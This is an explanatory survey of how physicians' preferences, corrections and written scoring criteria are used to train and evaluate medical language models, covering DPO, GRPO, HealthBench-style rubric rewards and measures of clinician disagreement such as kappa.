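A correction contains more information than a choice between notes because it shows which words were wrong. But Wang and colleagues paired the corrected note with the worst note, which differs from it in many other ways. Pairing the corrected note with its own uncorrected draft would have made the correction the only difference.

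The meaning of a preference also depends on the instructions. The physicians were told to judge whether a note was ready for use, correct and in the agreed format, and to ignore errors of medical knowledge if the information had come up in the conversation. These instructions make sense for a note, which should record what people said. But a note that accurately recorded a doctor's wrong advice could be preferred, so these pairs are a poor source for teaching a model what to advise.

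Four other physicians then rated notes on 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, the trained model scored 4.2 for both accuracy and completeness, while physicians' own notes scored 4.3 for accuracy and 4.1 for completeness. Gemini Pro scored highest on both measures and on readiness for use. It is unclear how much the doctors' choices contributed, because the blinded test included only the final version of the model. Two of the three physicians who labelled the pairs had the impression that the model invented fewer details after the first round, but this was not measured.

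### Scoring how a consultation unfolds

When taking a history, some doctors collect all the information before diagnosing, while others suggest a diagnosis early and test it with further questions. In *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that training a model on both habits makes it either diagnose too soon or keep asking questions without reaching a conclusion. They therefore replaced free choice with a standard procedure.

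Researchers used doctors' expertise to draw a flowchart of a consultation, then turned it into six rules. At least three annotators scored excerpts from 400 online consultations as 0, 1 or 2 for compliance with a rule, producing 2,400 scored samples. ChatGPT proposed the scores and the annotators corrected them. The researchers report that this made the annotators more consistent, but annotators would also look more consistent if they left most of its suggestions unchanged.

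A language model trained on 1,800 of these samples then scored the replies in 4,000 other consultations. Each had two candidate replies, the real doctor's and one from ChatGPT, along with the exchanges that followed or might have followed. The score of a reply is

$$S = v_0 + d\,v_1 + d^2 v_2 + \dots + d^n v_n$$

where $v_0$ is a weighted sum of the rule scores just after the reply, $v_1$ is the same sum one exchange later, and so on up to $n$ exchanges. The discount $d$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later exchanges. A goal has little weight if the steps before it are missing, so a diagnosis without questions earns little.

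Suppose $d$ is 0.5 and the score covers two later exchanges. An immediate diagnosis might have values of 1, 1 and 1, for a total of 1.75. A good question might have values of 0.5, 2 and 2, for a total of 2, so it scores higher even though its first value is lower. Answer B in the chest-pain example would benefit in the same way.

The higher-scoring reply became the preferred one for DPO. Two doctors then marked the trained model's consultations with 72 simulated patients, played by GPT-4 from detailed scripts. Correct diagnoses rose from 39.1% to 56.7%, compared with 42.6% when all six rules had equal weights and 47.7% without looking ahead beyond the immediate reply. The most useful comparison is with DISC-MedLLM, a medical model that reached 41.3% with the same base model, the same earlier training data and the same amount of preference data, but different preferences. This suggests that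 the content of the preferences made the difference, although 72 scripted patients are a small test.

### Language models in place of doctors

Researchers replace doctors as raters mainly because doctors' labelling takes so much time. Physician labelling was the most time-consuming step for Wang and colleagues, which is partly why they stopped after two rounds. They also considered asking physicians to edit Gemini's notes before training, but decided it would take too long.

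Dou, Zhang and colleagues, the group behind the flowchart, followed up with *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment* (2024), which compared several ways of having GPT-4 label preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of key symptoms, key tests and diagnoses that each resulting model got right with the simulated patients.

| How GPT-4 labelled the pairs | Symptoms | Tests | Diagnoses |
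|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.8 | 26.3 | 39.1 |
| Chose the reply it judged better | 6.6 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
| Applied the flowchart rules | 24.1 | 41.1 | 56.7 |
| Wrote a plan for each patient and judged replies by it | 32.1 | 58.6 | 67.5 |

When GPT-4 simply chose the better reply, the trained model recommended more tests but elicited fewer symptoms than before training. The same happened with a second base model, though the drop in symptoms elicited was smaller, from 15.9% to 14.5%. A rater who sees only one exchange may prefer a fuller reply to a short question.

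The last method did best and needed no expert. However, using its own plans, GPT-4 judged about 60% of the pairs to be ties, and for these it wrote a new, better reply as the preferred answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from better replies to imitate rather than better judgements. GPT-4 also simulated the patients in the test, so consultations that suited its plans may have gone unusually smoothly.

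None of this shows that a language model shares doctors' preferences. Wang and colleagues tested that by asking Gemini 1.0 to predict which of three notes a physician had preferred. It was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Current models are far more capable than Gemini 1.0 or GPT-4, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a model would do now. The test is still worth repeating with any model before using it as a substitute rater.

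### The infertility-care study

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, tested whether clinicians prefer the most accurate model. They used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Each model reads nine fields, including age, hormone levels, an ultrasound report and medical history. It then writes out its reasoning and makes five decisions: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the fertilisation technique, the drug protocol for stimulating the ovaries, and the starting dose.

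The decisions in the training data came from the records, and a language model generated the reasoning because writing thousands of explanations by hand would have cost too much. The model was given six example cases with reasoning that two specialists had curated.

The researchers compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the example answers word by word. The other three methods start from the resulting model.
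- DPO used a set of 1,678 cases with extra weight on rare and confusing ones. The answer based on the record was the preferred one, and the fine-tuned model's own answer was the rejected one.
- GRPO used the same set and rewarded decisions that matched the record.
- The fourth method added written guidelines to the prompt, with no further training.

The GRPO reward was

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{technique}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{protocol}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}}$$

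Each part scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, except the dose, which scores 1 if it is within 25 units of the recorded dose and 0.5 if it is within 50. An answer with the right type and technique, the wrong protocol and a dose 40 units off would score 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.6. The reasoning and the initial diagnosis do not count toward the score.

| Result on test records | Fine-tuning | GRPO | DPO | Guidelines in prompt |
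|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (type, technique, protocol) | 76.69% | 77.14% | 76.04% | 75.01% |
| Technique | 73.81% | 76.49% | 75.03% | 74.76% |
| Protocol | 63.70% | 62.36% | 60.90% | 59.44% |
| At least one recorded diagnosis named | 87.45% | 89.40% | 41.29% | 87.21% |
| Average dose error, in units | 43.88 | 44.94 | 45.12 | 48.38 |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy, but it beat fine-tuning by only 0.45 percentage points. In a test set of about 820 patients, GRPO chose the recorded technique for about 22 more patients than fine-tuning did, and the recorded protocol for about 11 fewer. The net gain was about 11 decisions out of nearly 2,500, and the researchers did not test whether it was statistically significant.

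Specialists in reproductive medicine then compared three answers for each of 100 cases without knowing their sources. One answer came from the fine-tuned model, one came from the GRPO model, and one was based on the treatment plan in the record. The specialists picked the fine-tuned model's answer as the best 51.2% of the time, the GRPO model's 26.2% and the one based on the recorded plan 22.7%.

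The specialists' ratings of the two models were much closer than these choices suggest. On a five-point scale, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the GRPO model for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and for the feasibility of the plan (4.21 against 4.09). Both differences were barely statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ratings for diagnosis did not differ significantly. The specialists found irrelevant or invented content more often in the fine-tuned model's reasoning than in the GRPO model's (18.6% against 15.0%).

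### Why accuracy and preference disagreed

Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower ratings for reasoning to its reward. The reward covered only final decisions, so the written reasoning could drift, while the fine-tuned model kept the step-by-step explanations it had learned to imitate. As further support, they note that the initial diagnosis was also outside the reward and that its ratings did not differ. But this seems to weaken their case, because GRPO's diagnoses matched the records more often than before, even though the reward did not cover them.

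The specialists may instead have favoured a familiar style. The fine-tuned model was trained on explanations patterned on specialists' own, and reasoning that follows the usual order may seem sounder than it is. A preference for style would also help explain why the specialists chose this model even though its answers contained more invented content. To test this, researchers could rewrite both models' answers in the same style, without changing any fact or decision, and ask the specialists to choose again. If the preference disappeared, style would be the better explanation. The study didn't include such a test, so its results don't show whether the other model's reasoning was worse or just less familiar.

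GRPO's plans could also have been worse in ways that matter to a specialist, since it did slightly worse on protocol and dose. But its protocol accuracy was only 1.3 percentage points lower, or about one case in 100, which is too small a difference to explain why the specialists chose the fine-tuned model about twice as often.

The accuracy measure is open to question because it counts a decision as correct if it matches the record, yet the specialists chose the recorded plan least often. Liu and colleagues point out that several drug protocols can suit the same patient, but a reasonable alternative to the recorded one earns no reward. The specialists' choices are hard to interpret, however, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the recorded plans came with written reasoning. If they didn't, the specialists may have chosen them less often for that reason alone.

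The experiment shows only that a very small gain in agreement with past treatment did not make specialists like the answers more, which is a narrower result than "paradox" in the title suggests. It doesn't show the effect of using clinicians' preferences as the reward, because none of the four methods trained on clinicians' choices. Even the DPO pairs contrasted the recorded treatment with the model's output, and the specialists never rated the DPO model.

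### One verdict on a whole answer

After DPO, the infertility model named at least one recorded diagnosis in only 41% of cases, down from 87%. Liu and colleagues suggest that when answers are long, the preferred and rejected texts share so much wording that the few decisive words have little influence on training. The choice of pairs may have worsened the drop, because in 300 of the 1,678 cases DPO treated the fine-tuned model's answer as the rejected one even though the model had already chosen the recorded technique and protocol.

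When two radiology reports differ only in whether they place a shadow in the left or right lung, a radiologist choosing between them knows which word decided the choice and which part of the image supports it. A single verdict on the whole report records neither. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* measured the effect by having three trained models score the same chest X-ray reports. For each report, the researchers recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical words most, relative to the starting model. By chance, each model would rank first a third of the time. The DPO model ranked first on 14% of reports. A model trained with MMedPO, which gives clinically important pairs more weight, ranked first on 27%, and one trained with the researchers' own method, FIRE-MPO, on 59%. These shares add up to 100%, so DPO's is low partly because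 FIRE-MPO's is high. On the non-medical words, however, the DPO model ranked first most often, at 36%.

FIRE-MPO starts with the minimal edits described earlier. If the model's answer is wrong, a language model replaces only the wrong words to make the preferred answer. If it is right, the language model introduces an error to make the rejected one. The reward then applies only to the words that differ. To tie those words to the image, the researchers make a second copy with noise over the relevant area, such as a tumour, and reverse the preference for that copy. Let $\Delta(v)$ be the reward for the differing words in the correct answer minus the reward for those in the wrong answer, given image $v$. For each pair, training reduces

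$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta(v)\big)\;-\;\gamma\,\log\sigma\big(-\Delta(v')\big)$$

where $v'$ is the damaged image and $\gamma$, set at 0.1, is the weight of the second term. The first term favours the correct words when the evidence is visible. The second penalises the model for favouring them when it is not, since it would then be guessing. A further penalty keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the starting model.

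The researchers averaged results over two sets of questions about medical images and one set of X-ray reports. A medical base model scored 61.2 before preference training, 64.5 after DPO and 69.7 after FIRE-MPO. On a general-purpose model, DPO lowered the score slightly, from 63.2 to 62.7, while FIRE-MPO raised it to 67.4.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the text, because without the damaged images the medical model still averaged 69.3 and the score for X-ray reports was about one point higher. Removing the penalty for drifting had a much larger effect, cutting the report score from 80.7 to 58.4, probably because a reward on a handful of words doesn't stop the rest of the answer from getting worse. In a separate test on one set of questions, the edited pairs also helped ordinary DPO, which scored 64.3 with them and 62.0 with pairs in the style of the reference answers.

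### Radiologists' preferences and simulated ones

Language models made the edits for FIRE-MPO, so its pairs simulate a clinician's corrections. Much of the recent work on radiology reports also relies on simulated preferences. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes its goal as aligning with radiologists' preferences, but it selects the better report using automatic measures that compare each one with a reference. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) presents the absence of human preference labels as an advantage, since its method needs only images and their existing reports.

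These methods use some clinical judgement, because the reference reports come from clinical practice. But the radiologists who wrote those reports did not compare them with a model's version, and might well have accepted the model's wording if they had. Treating every departure from the reference as an error therefore penalises harmless differences as well as dangerous ones.

In *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove harmless differences in wording between the preferred and rejected reports. A program lists the findings in the model's report that are invented, missing or wrongly stated as present or absent. GPT-4o then rewrites the report to match the facts in the reference while keeping the model's phrasing, and this version becomes the preferred report. The researchers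 compared the trained model's reports with the references on 14 findings, using an F1 score, which accounts for both missed findings and false alarms and ranges from 0 to 1. The score was 0.627 before preference training, 0.642 after training with the original references as the preferred reports, and 0.654 after training with the rewritten ones.

Simulated corrections can also reduce performance. In a simpler version of the method, GPT-4o rewrote reports without the list of errors, and the F1 score fell below its starting value to 0.615. With the list, the same version reached 0.645. GPT-4o's rewrites were fluent either way, so the researchers needed a separate check on the findings to make the rewrites useful for training.

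These studies use specialists' own choices less often. *MentalHospital* used clinicians' selections to train a grader, and the physicians in Wang and colleagues' study shaped a model that writes notes. A comparable experiment in radiology would have radiologists correct a model's drafts and would pair each draft with its correction. Each pair would record the radiologist's preference and the wording changes that explain it.

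## Training experiments with physician-written scoring criteria

A written criterion, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance", can score any answer to the question, including answers the policy has yet to write, whereas a corrected report shows only what was wrong with that report. This suits GRPO, which needs a new score for every answer in a group. In most of the experiments so far, a language model wrote the criteria. Physicians wrote or corrected them in some projects, but in others no physician saw them before training.

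### How HealthBench scores an answer

Over 11 months, 262 physicians from 26 specialties worked on HealthBench, a test with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different physician-written criteria. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), a later project that builds on HealthBench, lists the test's seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, responding under uncertainty, health data tasks, global health, depth of response, and fitting the answer to the reader's expertise.

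Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades the answer on each criterion, and its grades match physicians' judgments about as often as physicians' judgments match one another. OpenAI also released two smaller versions. One keeps only 34 general criteria that several physicians agreed on. The other, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations on which models scored poorly, and many training studies report their results on it.

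The score for one answer is

$$s=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0}p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator counts only positive points, so it is the highest total an answer can reach. Here is an invented rubric for the man with chest pain, applied to answer C, the long and reassuring overview.

| Criterion | Points | Does C meet it? | Points for C |
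|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Says the pain could come from his heart | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Asks about or lists warning signs, such as sweating | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +4 | No | 0 |
| Advises waiting to see whether the pain settles | −8 | Yes | −8 |

Answer C gets 3 of a possible 25 points, or 0.12. Without the negative criterion it would have scored 0.44. Answer A meets the first, second and fourth criteria and scores 0.80. Answer B, which asks about warning signs before deciding on an ambulance, scores 0.20. By choosing these criteria, the rubric's author has settled any disagreement about A and B in favour of A.

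Answer D, which recommends an antacid and a night's sleep, scores −0.32. HealthBench allows individual answers to score below zero, but if the average across answers is negative, it reports zero.

### Turning criteria into a reward

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write criteria for about 20,000 medical prompts, an average of 7.5 per prompt. GPT-4o based them on a reference answer for each prompt, and the paper describes no physician check of the criteria. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood over the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends starting with about 150. The rubric therefore makes "about 150" essential, and if that figure is wrong, a model trained on the rubric will be rewarded for recommending the wrong dose.

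The researchers compared two ways of turning such a list into a reward. In the first, the grader checks the criteria one at a time and a formula combines the verdicts:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls have positive weights because the researchers word them as errors avoided, such as "avoids misinformation". Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, and the pitfall is "avoids advising him to wait". A reply that declines to give any advice then earns 0.9 out of 2.9, or 0.31, whereas it would earn nothing under HealthBench's formula.

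In the second method, the grader reads the whole list of criteria and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This method did best overall. On HealthBench, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on marks from a grader with no criteria.

The experiment on HealthBench's own conversations is more informative about the physicians' contribution because some runs differed only in where the criteria came from. The table gives scores out of 100 on the 1,000 conversations the researchers set aside.

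| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Grader's mark, no criteria | 23.9 |
| Grader's mark, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Criteria written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The gap between the last two rows is too small to rank them. Model-written criteria did about as well as physician-written ones, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. In HealthBench those answers also come from physicians, so the reward still relied on physicians' knowledge but required less work from them.

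In a related set of runs, removing either the importance labels or the pitfalls did not lower the score. It was 37.2 with the full rubric, 38.8 without the labels and 37.2 without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfalls because good ones require anticipating the most serious mistakes. An average over 1,000 conversations is also poorly suited to detecting the rare dangerous answers that pitfalls are meant to prevent.

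Training on criteria seems to work better than training on example answers. A model fine-tuned on the experts' answers scored only 20.4 in the same experiment. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy the physicians' criteria for 3,000 HealthBench conversations. The model's score rose from 41.3 to about 52 on those conversations but showed no lasting gain on 2,000 others. With a reward, the model generates several answers and training favors the ones that score higher, whereas an example gives it only one good answer.

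### A test on heart questions

The choice of formula can affect accuracy considerably. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the heart-related part of Gunjal and colleagues' data and tested it on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples. Accuracy was 36.2% before training, 39.6% after training with the criterion-by-criterion formula and 41.2% with whole-list marks. Their own formula, which adds a bonus that grows with the number of criteria, reached 50.2%.

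They argue that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than meeting five of five and should earn more. That can't fully explain the gain, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Those answers are all scored with the same rubric, so a factor that is equal for all of them cancels out of the advantage. The gain more likely comes from how the formula spreads out partly correct answers within a group.

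One clinician then reviewed 56 of the trained model's answers and found 61% of them acceptable. The clinician labelled one answer unsafe, which the paper's summary reports as under 2%. On a separate harm scale, the clinician judged that eight answers (14%) could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further clinical input. Five answers missed an emergency referral and four gave false reassurance.

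The lowest mark, 2.6 out of 5, was for awareness of context, and the most common fault was failing to ask for missing information. The training data may explain this. Many of its prompts resemble exam questions, which supply all the relevant facts, so their criteria are unlikely to reward asking the patient for more information.

### Physicians correcting a model's drafts

Lyu and colleagues gave physicians a larger role. They collected 7,034 medical questions that real users had put to chatbots, each with two answers from different models. Three physicians chose the better answer to each question by majority vote. The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and it drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked errors, unclear wording and omissions in the draft, and a second checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through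 another round of review. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

The work involved 111 physicians, took 632 hours and cost $15,173. Each question cost about $2 and took about five and a half minutes, split between at least two physicians. If that time includes the three choices between answers, each judgement took about a minute, which is enough to catch an obvious error in a list of criteria but not to look up a dose.

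Lyu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the draft criteria and on the corrected versions. On HealthBench Hard it scored 5.2 before training, 21.2 with the drafts and 22.9 with the corrections. The gap was wider on the full HealthBench, where it scored 46.9 with the drafts and 51.0 with the corrections. The corrections also improved results on a separate test of medical reasoning, but they lowered the score on a test of safety and ethics from 85.3 to 81.7. This fits poorly with the researchers' claim that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

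The comparison measures only what the editing added. The drafts already reflected physicians' views, because GPT-5.1 knew which answer they preferred.

### Criteria that apply to many questions

Even at $2 a question, physicians can't correct rubrics for every prompt a developer might want to use. But many criteria repeat the same idea. For example, "does not invent a potassium result" and "does not invent an allergy" both require sticking to the facts given.

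Lyu and colleagues grouped their corrected criteria by meaning and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. For example, one principle calls for calm language, next steps in order, and clear advice on when to seek emergency care in cases that may turn out to be serious. For each new question, GPT-5.1 selects the relevant principles, 23 on average, and turns them into specific criteria. Physicians agreed on the principles but did not check the criteria GPT-5.1 wrote from them.

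A model trained with these criteria on the original 7,034 questions scored 24.4 on HealthBench Hard, slightly above the 22.9 for training with criteria that physicians had corrected one by one. Adding 16,872 new questions raised the score to 27.2. With computing time held constant, training on more questions worked better than repeating fewer of them.

Yang and colleagues at the US company Optum started with HealthBench's physician-written criteria for health data tasks, such as writing a clinical note. A program grouped the criteria by meaning, and experts refined the groups into 29 general criteria. Two experts from the company's lab, whom the paper doesn't describe as physicians, checked 500 of the group assignments and agreed on 95%.

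Unlike Lyu and colleagues, they use the general wording unchanged. A language model rates how relevant each criterion is to the prompt and keeps the best matches, usually 11 or 12. With this selection step, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.5 on held-out health data tasks, compared with 5.1 when all 29 criteria applied to every prompt. The same model scored 32.1 when GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria for each prompt. Training on the physicians' original criteria gave broadly similar results to training on the 29 general criteria. The general criteria also did best on a Chinese test of safety and effectiveness that was not used to design them, which is better evidence that they carry over to new material.

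The reward is the number of good criteria met minus the number of bad ones met, divided by the number of criteria. The criteria are unweighted, so when both apply, laying out a note under the standard headings counts as much as recognising a life-threatening condition. Another of the 29 criteria is met if the answer simply suggests seeing a healthcare provider, as answer C does.

Yang and colleagues contrast the few weeks their two experts worked with the 11 months physicians spent on HealthBench. But their method depends on HealthBench, so it extends the physicians' work to more questions without eliminating the need for it.

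### Criteria that three models agree on

*ConRub-Med* uses criteria written by AI models without help from physicians. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each generate 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and all three must agree on a criterion for it to be kept. A fourth model removes errors. At most ten criteria remain, and the researchers add two standard ones on factual correctness and appropriateness.

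Two medical experts rated criteria for 17 questions, 136 from the full method and 136 from a single model. Both judged 99% of the full method's criteria clinically relevant, against about 86% of the single model's. They rated medical validity high in both sets, with little difference between them. Agreement between models is therefore a good filter for irrelevant criteria, but it can't remove an error that all three models share, and it discards useful points that only one model produced.

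The scoring also differs. The grader marks each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average of these marks minus a penalty for excessive length. An answer that tells the man with chest pain to drive himself to hospital scores −1 on that criterion, whereas a yes-or-no check would score it the same as an answer that never mentions driving. Different answers can still get the same average. An answer with two criteria correct and one wrong averages 1/3, as does an answer with one correct and two missing.

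Both *ConRub-Med* and Lyu and colleagues started from versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model, so their results on HealthBench Hard can be compared.

| Criteria used for the reward | Physicians' part in the criteria | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues: drafts | Chose the better answer | 7,034 | 21.2 |
| Lyu and colleagues: corrected drafts | Also corrected the criteria | 7,034 | 22.9 |
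| Lyu and colleagues: from principles | Agreed the principles | 23,906 | 27.2 |
| *ConRub-Med*: one model | None | 5,166 | 23.6 to 26.0 |
| *ConRub-Med*: three models agree | None | 5,166 | 32.7 |
| *ConRub-Med*: full method | None | 5,166 | 39.0 |

The highest HealthBench Hard score in the table came from training with criteria that no physician wrote or corrected, so a high score on that benchmark doesn't show that physicians helped with the training. The comparison also doesn't show that physicians add nothing, because the two projects used different questions, scoring rules and lengths of training. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 training steps, when their scores levelled off, while the other project trained for hundreds.

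The training seems mainly to have taught the small model what a good answer should include, rather than much new medical knowledge. With the full method, it scored 39.0, overtaking GPT-5 Mini, one of the models that had written its criteria, which scored 37.7. But on a set of hard medical exam questions, it rose only from 16.6 to 17.0, while GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1. The share of prompts on which the model followed formatting and similar instructions also fell from 87% to 75%. It fell to about 45% in the two versions that used the three models' agreed criteria without the tie-breaking comparisons.

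### Criteria based on the patient's later record

Unlike the others, the criteria in *CLR-voyance* draw on what happened later in the patient's care. Nagar and colleagues cut each hospital record at a random point, usually near the middle, and showed the model being trained only the earlier part. Another model, Qwen3-32B, read the whole record and wrote a question that could be answered from the earlier part, a reference answer supported by at least one later event, and the criteria. For example, the question might be whether a patient's antibiotic dose needs to change because of poor kidney function. If the team later reduced the dose, the criteria would reward advice to reduce it.

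The reward is therefore based mostly on what the team did, and the patient's recovery affects it only through the choice of records. The formula is the same as HealthBench's, except that an individual answer cannot score below zero. Dangerous advice and a useless reply may therefore both score zero, in which case GRPO does not train the model to prefer one over the other.

On held-out cases, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.3 before training and 78.0 after it. The researchers then applied only the largest 15% or so of the weight changes from training to the original model, which raised the score to 84.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from a step that involved no new reward. GPT-5 scored 77.8, but it had not been trained on criteria of this kind with the same grader. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the small model rose from 36.4 to 41.5.

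Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors checked the criteria after training. They judged 89% of the criteria relevant and rewrote or added very few. In blinded comparisons with GPT-5, the surgeons preferred the trained model 86% of the time, and the family doctors preferred it 48% of the time. Its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons liked the extra length, and one comment reads "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer recommended tests.

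The physicians' comments also describe errors that the criteria had not prevented. The model sometimes proposed a new drug without mentioning those the patient already took, gave too little weight to advanced age, or suggested a heart attack on little evidence and recommended aggressive treatment. Nagar and colleagues propose new criteria for drug interactions and age. Writing such criteria is a good use of a physician's time because it corrects every later rubric.

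A public hospital has used the system for more than six months to draft the parts of patients' notes that need reasoning, such as the assessment and plan. Earlier models, trained on the hospital's notes with fine-tuning and DPO, learned the style but did poorly on these parts. Doctors choose which parts of a note the system drafts, and accept or edit the text before saving it. The system produces thousands of notes a day. This use is evidence that it fits into the hospital's work, but doesn't show that its plans are right.

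### Physicians' opinions or clinical guidelines

A more basic objection is that physician-written criteria are expert opinion, which evidence-based medicine usually ranks below clinical trials and systematic reviews. Professional bodies write guidelines to summarize that stronger evidence, but a physician's criterion may instead reflect a local habit or something learned twenty years ago. Having several physicians agree removes personal quirks but not shared habits. If doctors commonly give too much fluid in sepsis, as Komorowski and colleagues say, a panel of doctors could easily award points for recommending too much.

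One reply is that guidelines don't cover much of what the criteria score. Four of HealthBench's seven themes concern how to answer: whether to ask for more information, how to express uncertainty, how much detail to give and how to suit the reader. A guideline on chest pain can settle whether the man needs an ambulance, but it won't cover how to explain this to someone who hopes an antacid will be enough.

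Another is that physicians already have guidelines in mind when they write criteria. Two of the 29 criteria that Yang and colleagues derived from physicians' work require the answer to follow the latest clinical guidelines. But neither names a guideline or an edition, so the grader has to rely on memory. The bicarbonate example has the same weakness, since its reference answer describes the dose as in line with "safe clinical guidelines" without identifying any. A rubric that mentions guidelines without naming them looks more reliable than opinion but isn't.

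Guidelines also involve opinion, because the expert panels that write them rely on their own judgement where trials are lacking. Guidelines differ between countries, and most cover one disease at a time, while many patients have several. The family doctors in Nagar and colleagues' study objected to exhaustive testing partly because resources are limited, and the right amount of testing given those limits depends on the hospital.

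The objection is strongest for criteria about facts, such as a drug, a dose or the need for a test. These criteria could cite a particular guideline and its date, and the grader could be given the relevant passage. Physicians would still have to judge how an answer should communicate and how many points to deduct for each failure. None of these training studies compared a reward built from guidelines with one built from physicians' opinions, so they don't show how much the choice would change a model's advice.

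## Measurements of how often clinicians disagree

To check HealthBench's grading, OpenAI had physicians decide independently whether a model's answer met a given criterion. They did not all agree in 22.5% of cases, and some of the agreement in the rest was due to chance. It is hard to tell from this figure alone whether the criteria are unusually vague or physicians always disagree this much.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

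Percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, depends heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose two physicians each decide whether each of 100 answers meets a criterion. Here are two possible results, both with 80% agreement.

| | About half the answers meet it | Most answers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 40 | 78 |
| Both say "not met" | 40 | 2 |
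| Only the first says "met" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says "met" | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the right-hand column, each physician says "met" 88% of the time. Two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of the answers. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

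$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It can be low even when clinicians agree often, because chance agreement is already high when nearly every answer passes. It therefore helps to have both kappa and $p_o$.

The labels for kappa values are conventions. A kappa of 0.45 is "moderate" on the scale in *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which calls the usual cutoff for good reliability arbitrary. The same value is "good" in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013).

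For marks on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or from chance. Some versions don't count one rater being consistently stricter than another as disagreement. If one clinician marks three answers 2, 3 and 4, and another marks them 3, 4 and 5, these versions give the value for perfect agreement, even though the two clinicians gave different marks to every answer.

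### Biopsies, psychiatric diagnoses and X-rays

In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) compared 115 US pathologists with a panel of three experts. Each pathologist read 60 biopsies, and 75.3% of the 6,900 readings matched the panel's final diagnosis. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it). For atypia, 35% of readings were milder than the panel's diagnosis and 17% more severe.

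The panel's diagnosis was also an opinion, since its three members all agreed on only 75% of the cases before discussing them. The 75.3% rate does not represent ordinary practice, because the researchers included extra cases of atypia and showed only one slide per case.

Pathologists also sometimes disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-read their own cases after six months. They gave the same diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of atypia cases. The pathologists studied by Elmore and colleagues matched the experts on atypia almost as often.

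In the DSM-5 field trials, which tested definitions for the American manual of mental disorders, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.28 for major depression and about zero for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression. Results also varied by hospital. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at one hospital and 0.27 at another. Some of the disagreement may come from patients describing their symptoms differently from one interview to the next.

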